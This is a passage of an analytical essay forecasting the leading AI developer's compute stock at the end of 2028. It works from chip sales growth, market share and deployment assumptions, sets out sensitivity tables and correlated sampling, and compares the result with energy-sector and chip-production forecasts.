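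Dean replied that AI 2027 is a modal forecast, not a median one. In the comments signed romeo, he called it a plausible story on "the faster side" of what the team expected. He agreed that $140 billion would be a poor median forecast for someone who doesn't assume the scenario's progress in AI, but thought the number might even be conservative given that progress.

The critics' case now looks much weaker. If Anthropic earns $50–58 billion in 2026, its revenue would need to grow 2.4- to 2.8-fold in 2027 to reach $140 billion, and it has recently grown faster than that. A wider group of forecasters also underestimated revenue. The AI Digest, a forecasting and education project, asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that the respondents predicted only about half of the leading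 AI companies' combined revenue.

In another exchange, a commenter argued that companies would not start training models on Nvidia's Rubin chips before late 2026, and probably not until 2027. Romeo agreed and acknowledged that he had never updated the forecast for the Rubin plans Nvidia announced in March 2025. Nvidia's accounts show no Rubin sales up to July 2026, which supports the later date.

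They also discussed press reports that seemed to show OpenAI receiving very few Blackwell chips. Romeo replied that he would be very surprised if OpenAI's Blackwells amounted to less than a million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The chip mix that Epoch AI uses for OpenAI implies about 1.07 million, so he was narrowly right.

### What two years can and cannot test

Outcomes for 2025 and 2026 can rule out forecasts that were badly wrong, such as one that had AI chip sales levelling off after the first rush for H100s. They can also show which inputs were wrong. For example, Dean assumed that the price of compute would fall, and a 2027 budget that relies on this assumption will buy far fewer chips than expected.

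But 2025 was fairly easy to forecast in April 2025, because Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had already announced their spending for the year, and Dean used those announcements. Production in 2027 is harder to forecast, and it accounts for 60 million of the 100 million H100e in Dean's final stock.

Two years are also too few to distinguish similar growth rates. After one year, a stock growing 2.5-fold a year is only 11% larger than one growing 2.25-fold, and a 15% error in the sales data would hide the difference. After four years the gap is 52%, which an error of that size would not hide.

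The four forecasts in the scorecard all depended on strong demand for AI, so they are not four separate successes. Strong demand raises revenue, which pays for more compute, which adds to chip sales. If demand had collapsed in 2025, all four forecasts would probably have been too high. Dean and Aschenbrenner also both expected the boom to continue, and it did, so their combined record is little evidence of how either method would perform in a slump.

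## Combining the steps into a range for 2028

To project the leading developer's compute at the end of 2028, we need a starting stock, a growth rate for additions, the leader's share and a split between uses. Readers can substitute their own values for any of these and repeat the arithmetic.

If sales have kept growing at their recent pace, manufacturers will have sold about 51 million H100e by the end of 2026, including 31 million in 2026 alone. Starting from the last quarter of 2025 gives a similar figure for 2026 sales. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts that quarter's sales at 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia and about 4.5 million for the five largest makers together. If quarterly sales grew 2.5-fold a year from there, they would total 33 million in 2026.

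### Three growth rates and three shares

If additions grow by a factor of g in both 2027 and 2028, then

**H100e sold by the end of 2028 = 51 million + 31 million × (g + g²)**

Chips sold in the last quarter of 2028 won't be running by year-end if the deployment lag is one quarter. With steady growth, that quarter accounts for 30% to 34% of the year's sales.

The slow path of 1.6-fold growth is what the cloud companies could pay for if capex grew only as fast as their cash flow. The fast path continues the sales trend of 2.5-fold growth, and keeping that up would badly strain finance and power in 2028. The middle path of 2.0-fold growth is slightly below what the packaging plans imply. The shares are the low, central and high estimates for whichever developer is largest at the end of 2028. Amounts in the table are in millions of H100e.

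| Growth in additions | Added in 2027 and 2028 | Sold by end of 2028 | Running | Leader at 12% | Leader at 17% | Leader at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 50, 79 | 180 | 157 | 19 | 27 | 39 |
| 2.0-fold | 62, 124 | 237 | 198 | 24 | 34 | 49 |
| 2.5-fold | 78, 194 | 322 | 256 | 31 | 44 | 64 |

The central result is 34 million H100e, about six times what OpenAI is likely to have at the end of 2026.

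The next table divides those 34 million between uses. Customers get 30%, 50% or 65%, which covers the likely range for 2028. Final training runs get 15% of the rest, the average for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai in the years with data, and experiments in the broad sense get what remains.

| Customers' share | Final training runs | Experiments and other research | Customer inference |
|---|---|---|---|
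| 30% | 3.5 million | 20 million | 10 million |
| 50% | 2.5 million | 14 million | 17 million |
| 65% | 1.8 million | 10 million | 22 million |

These are yearly averages, not the size of a single run.

### The size of one training run

People usually measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications it performs. Suppose the leader has 34 million H100e and starts a run at the very end of 2028 on 20% of them, or 6.7 million. The run lasts 120 days, or about 10.4 million seconds, and the chips reach 30% of their 16-bit peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second:

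6.7 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 10.4 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

A run of this size would use most of a year's budget for final training runs, as GPT-4.5 did at OpenAI in 2024. Training for six months at 40% of peak would give about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and so would training in 8-bit arithmetic with utilization kept at 30%.

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 2028 run would be 40 times larger, but that is much slower growth than the roughly fivefold a year Epoch AI finds for leading language models since 2020. If that trend continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would reach 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2028. A developer would need 45 million H100e to do that much training in 120 days at 16-bit precision, which is more than its whole fleet in the central case. Even 8-bit training would take two-thirds of the fleet. Growth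 in the largest training runs therefore probably has to slow before 2029, unless developers run them for much longer.

### Why the extremes are unlikely

The nine combinations run from 19 million to 64 million H100e. That is too wide for a 90% range, because each end requires both inputs to be extreme at once. If each extreme value had a 5% chance and the two were unrelated, they would occur together once in 400 cases.

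The leader's share and the world total are related, because the leader's chips are part of that total. On the middle path, the leader has 34 million H100e and everyone else has 164 million. If the leader's suppliers built another 16 million for it without taking chips from anyone else, the world total would rise to 214 million and the leader's share to 23%.

A supply limit, by contrast, can raise the leader's share while lowering the world total. Suppose a memory shortage holds the world to the slow path's 157 million, but the leader still gets its 34 million because it has long contracts. Its share is then 21%, above the central 17%, and other buyers absorb the whole shortfall. Multiplying the slow path's total by a 12% share would leave out this case.

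A financial slump could lower both world AI compute and the leading developer's share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on outside money than Google does, so they would probably lose share if lenders lent less. But Google DeepMind might then be the leader, which would limit the fall in the leader's share.

### Random sampling with correlated inputs

Forecasters handle such links by drawing the inputs at random thousands of times, multiplying each pair and looking at the spread of the results. They use a correlation, r, between −1 and 1 to set how closely the inputs move together. At 1 they always rise and fall together, at 0 they are unrelated, and at −1 one always falls when the other rises.

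For each draw, a computer picks two numbers, a and b, from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Then

**running stock = 198 million × e^(0.15 × a)**

**leader's share = 17% × e^(0.223 × c), where c = r × a + √(1 − r²) × b**

With the constants 0.15 and 0.223, about 90% of draws fall within the ranges used above. Four pairs of numbers are enough to show the correlation's effect.

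| a | b | Running stock | Share and leader's H100e, r = 0 | Share and leader's H100e, r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 230 million | 19%, 44 million | 17%, 39 million |
| −1.2 | 0.3 | 165 million | 18%, 30 million | 21%, 34 million |
| 0.2 | −1.0 | 204 million | 14%, 28 million | 14%, 28 million |
| −0.4 | 1.3 | 186 million | 23%, 42 million | 23%, 43 million |

In the first two rows, the negative correlation pulls the result towards the middle, because a larger stock comes with a smaller share. With many draws, 90% of the results fall between 24 and 46 million H100e if the correlation r is −0.5, between 22 and 52 million if it is 0, and between 20 and 57 million if it is 0.5. At r = 1 the range is 18 to 62 million, almost the same as the range from multiplying the extremes.

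There is no good data for choosing r. Epoch AI faces the same problem when it estimates developers' compute. It uses a correlation of 0.5 between DeepMind's share of Google Cloud's compute and its share of the rest of Google's. Drawing the two independently would make the range for DeepMind's overall share nearly a fifth narrower. Epoch AI draws Google's stocks of Nvidia chips and TPUs independently, but notes that one could argue for a positive or negative correlation. An error in Google's total would affect both stocks, while buying more of one kind could mean buying less of the other.

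For 2028, shortages push r below zero and the risk of a slump pushes it above. Zero seems a reasonable compromise.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The range for 2026 sales is about 16% either way, similar to the error in Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's main chips.

| Input | Range | Leader's H100e at the end of 2028 | Difference |
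|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's share | 12% to 25% | 24 to 49 million | 26 million |
| Yearly growth in additions | 1.6-fold to 2.5-fold | 27 to 44 million | 17 million |
| Sales in 2026 | 26 to 36 million H100e | 29 to 38 million | 10 million |
| Deployment lag | two quarters to half a quarter | 28 to 37 million | 9 million |
| Life of a chip | three to six years | 30 to 34 million | 3 million |

This ranking depends on the range assumed for each input. For someone confident that the share will be between 14% and 20%, growth in additions would matter more than the share. Growth also matters more over longer periods. By the end of 2030, the world stock would be four times as large on the fast path as on the slow one.

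If all five inputs vary independently, the 90% range for the leader is about 21 to 55 million H100e. Growth and share alone give 22 to 52 million, so the other three inputs widen the range only slightly.

The split between customer use and research doesn't affect the leader's total, but it does affect how much is left for research and training. With 34 million H100e, the leader has 12 million left if customers use 65%, and 24 million if they use 30%. For a forecast of research compute, this split matters about as much as the leader's share of world compute.

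### Comparison with longer forecasts

For a scenario called *Europe 2031*, Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues (2026) forecast that the world's AI compute will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 by 2031, with yearly growth slowing from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. Assuming a steady slowdown over the five years reproduces their total and gives about 66 gigawatts at the end of 2026, 126 at the end of 2027 and 209 at the end of 2028.

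Their forecast adds 143 gigawatts over 2027 and 2028, which would power 179 to 260 million new H100e at 550 to 800 watts each. The middle path adds 186 million H100e in those years, and the fast path adds 271 million. The forecast is therefore probably more optimistic about 2028 than the middle path, even though it projects slower growth each year.

Their figure for the end of 2027 is also about twice Dean's 62 gigawatts. Both forecasts grow about fourfold over 2026 and 2027, so almost all of the difference comes from the starting point. Dean's forecast starts from 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The 30 gigawatts comes from Epoch AI, which calculates power from the number of chips sold and their rated power, so it includes chips that aren't running yet. Measuring compute in gigawatts also gives more weight to Chinese chips, which use more electricity for the same work. Juijn and colleagues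 point out that China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only 5% in H100e.

They expect growth to slow mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. They assume there will be about 700 of these machines by 2031, enough to make a total of 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 to 2031, or about half that if other products take half the capacity. Their forecast is below even the lower limit, but this is weak evidence about 2028 because the limit is a total for the whole period. The forecast is also not independent of Dean's, because it draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's work from April 2025, which projected that AI compute would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030.

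Energy and property forecasters expect much slower growth. The International Energy Agency expects the power demand of AI data centres to double by 2030 (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026). The property firm JLL expects the capacity of all data centres to rise from 103 to 200 gigawatts by 2030 (EconoTimes, *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten*, 2026). The middle path needs 102 to 149 gigawatts of new power in 2027 and 2028 alone, more than the 97 gigawatts JLL expects all data centres to add by 2030. Even the slow path needs 71 to 103 gigawatts in those two years.

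Different definitions of power can't explain much of this gap, because average use and peak capacity should grow at about the same rate. The IEA seems to give more weight to limits on the electricity grid, which it thinks is barely keeping up. It also counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, at most half of what the middle path requires. To reach the middle path, companies would have to announce and build many more sites in two years. That is possible, given how fast some recent sites have gone up, but the need for so many more sites is a good reason to consider the slow path more likely than the fast one.

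Chip forecasts fit the middle path better. Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, reports forecasts that about 4 million TPUs will be produced in 2026, 5 million in 2027 and 7 million in 2028. TPUs made up roughly 22% of the compute sold in the third quarter of 2026, averaging 2.5 H100e each. To keep that share on the middle path, the 7 million TPUs of 2028 would have to average 3.9 H100e each, an increase of about 25% a year, which looks achievable.

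The 2026 forecast may be too high, though. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. That makes about 1.3 million for the two quarters, so the other two quarters would have to supply 2.7 million to meet the forecast.

The leader's 34 million H100e would need about 21 to 28 gigawatts. OpenAI's published targets imply only about 16 gigawatts at the end of 2028, so the central case requires OpenAI to beat its targets or a rival to overtake it. CRN reports that Broadcom's plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could contribute to either outcome. So far, only the first gigawatt has financing.

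New developers are unlikely to take much of the leader's share. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has a median estimate of 0.7 gigawatts for Thinking Machines Lab at the end of 2028, about half a percent of the world's running compute on the middle path.

### Figures to watch in 2027

The leader's share matters most to the result, but it is also the input with the least regular reporting.

Growth in additions is easier to follow because it can be estimated from chip revenue. If compute per dollar keeps improving 30% a year, revenue has to grow about 11% a quarter for additions to double each year. Revenue growth of 5% a quarter would match the slow path, and 18% would match the fast one.

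| Figure | When and where it appears | Value that fits the middle path |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capacity | No fixed date; last published in a January 2026 blog post | About 5.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense | Quarterly reports to the US securities regulator, once its shares trade | An average of $17.7 billion a quarter from October 2026 to September 2027 |
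| Nvidia's compute revenue, and Rubin's part of it | Quarterly results in late February, May, August and November | Growth of about 11% a quarter |
| Broadcom's AI chip revenue | Quarterly results in December 2026, then March, June and September | Growth of about 11% a quarter |
| Capex plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Year-end results in late January and early February | About $1.1 trillion in total for 2027 |
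| Start of N3 production at TSMC's new Tainan factory | TSMC's calls in January, April, July and October | First half of 2027 |

Anthropic's $17.7 billion is a quarter of its existing commitments for those twelve months. A lower figure would suggest that suppliers were delivering late or that Anthropic had cancelled some of its short-term contracts.

Broadcom's December results will be the earliest of these. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* gives the company's forecast for the quarter as $21.7 billion, 30% more than the previous quarter. That growth is faster than even the fast path requires, but sales come in bursts, so it would be safer to base any change to the growth rate on an average over two or three quarters that includes Nvidia's revenue.
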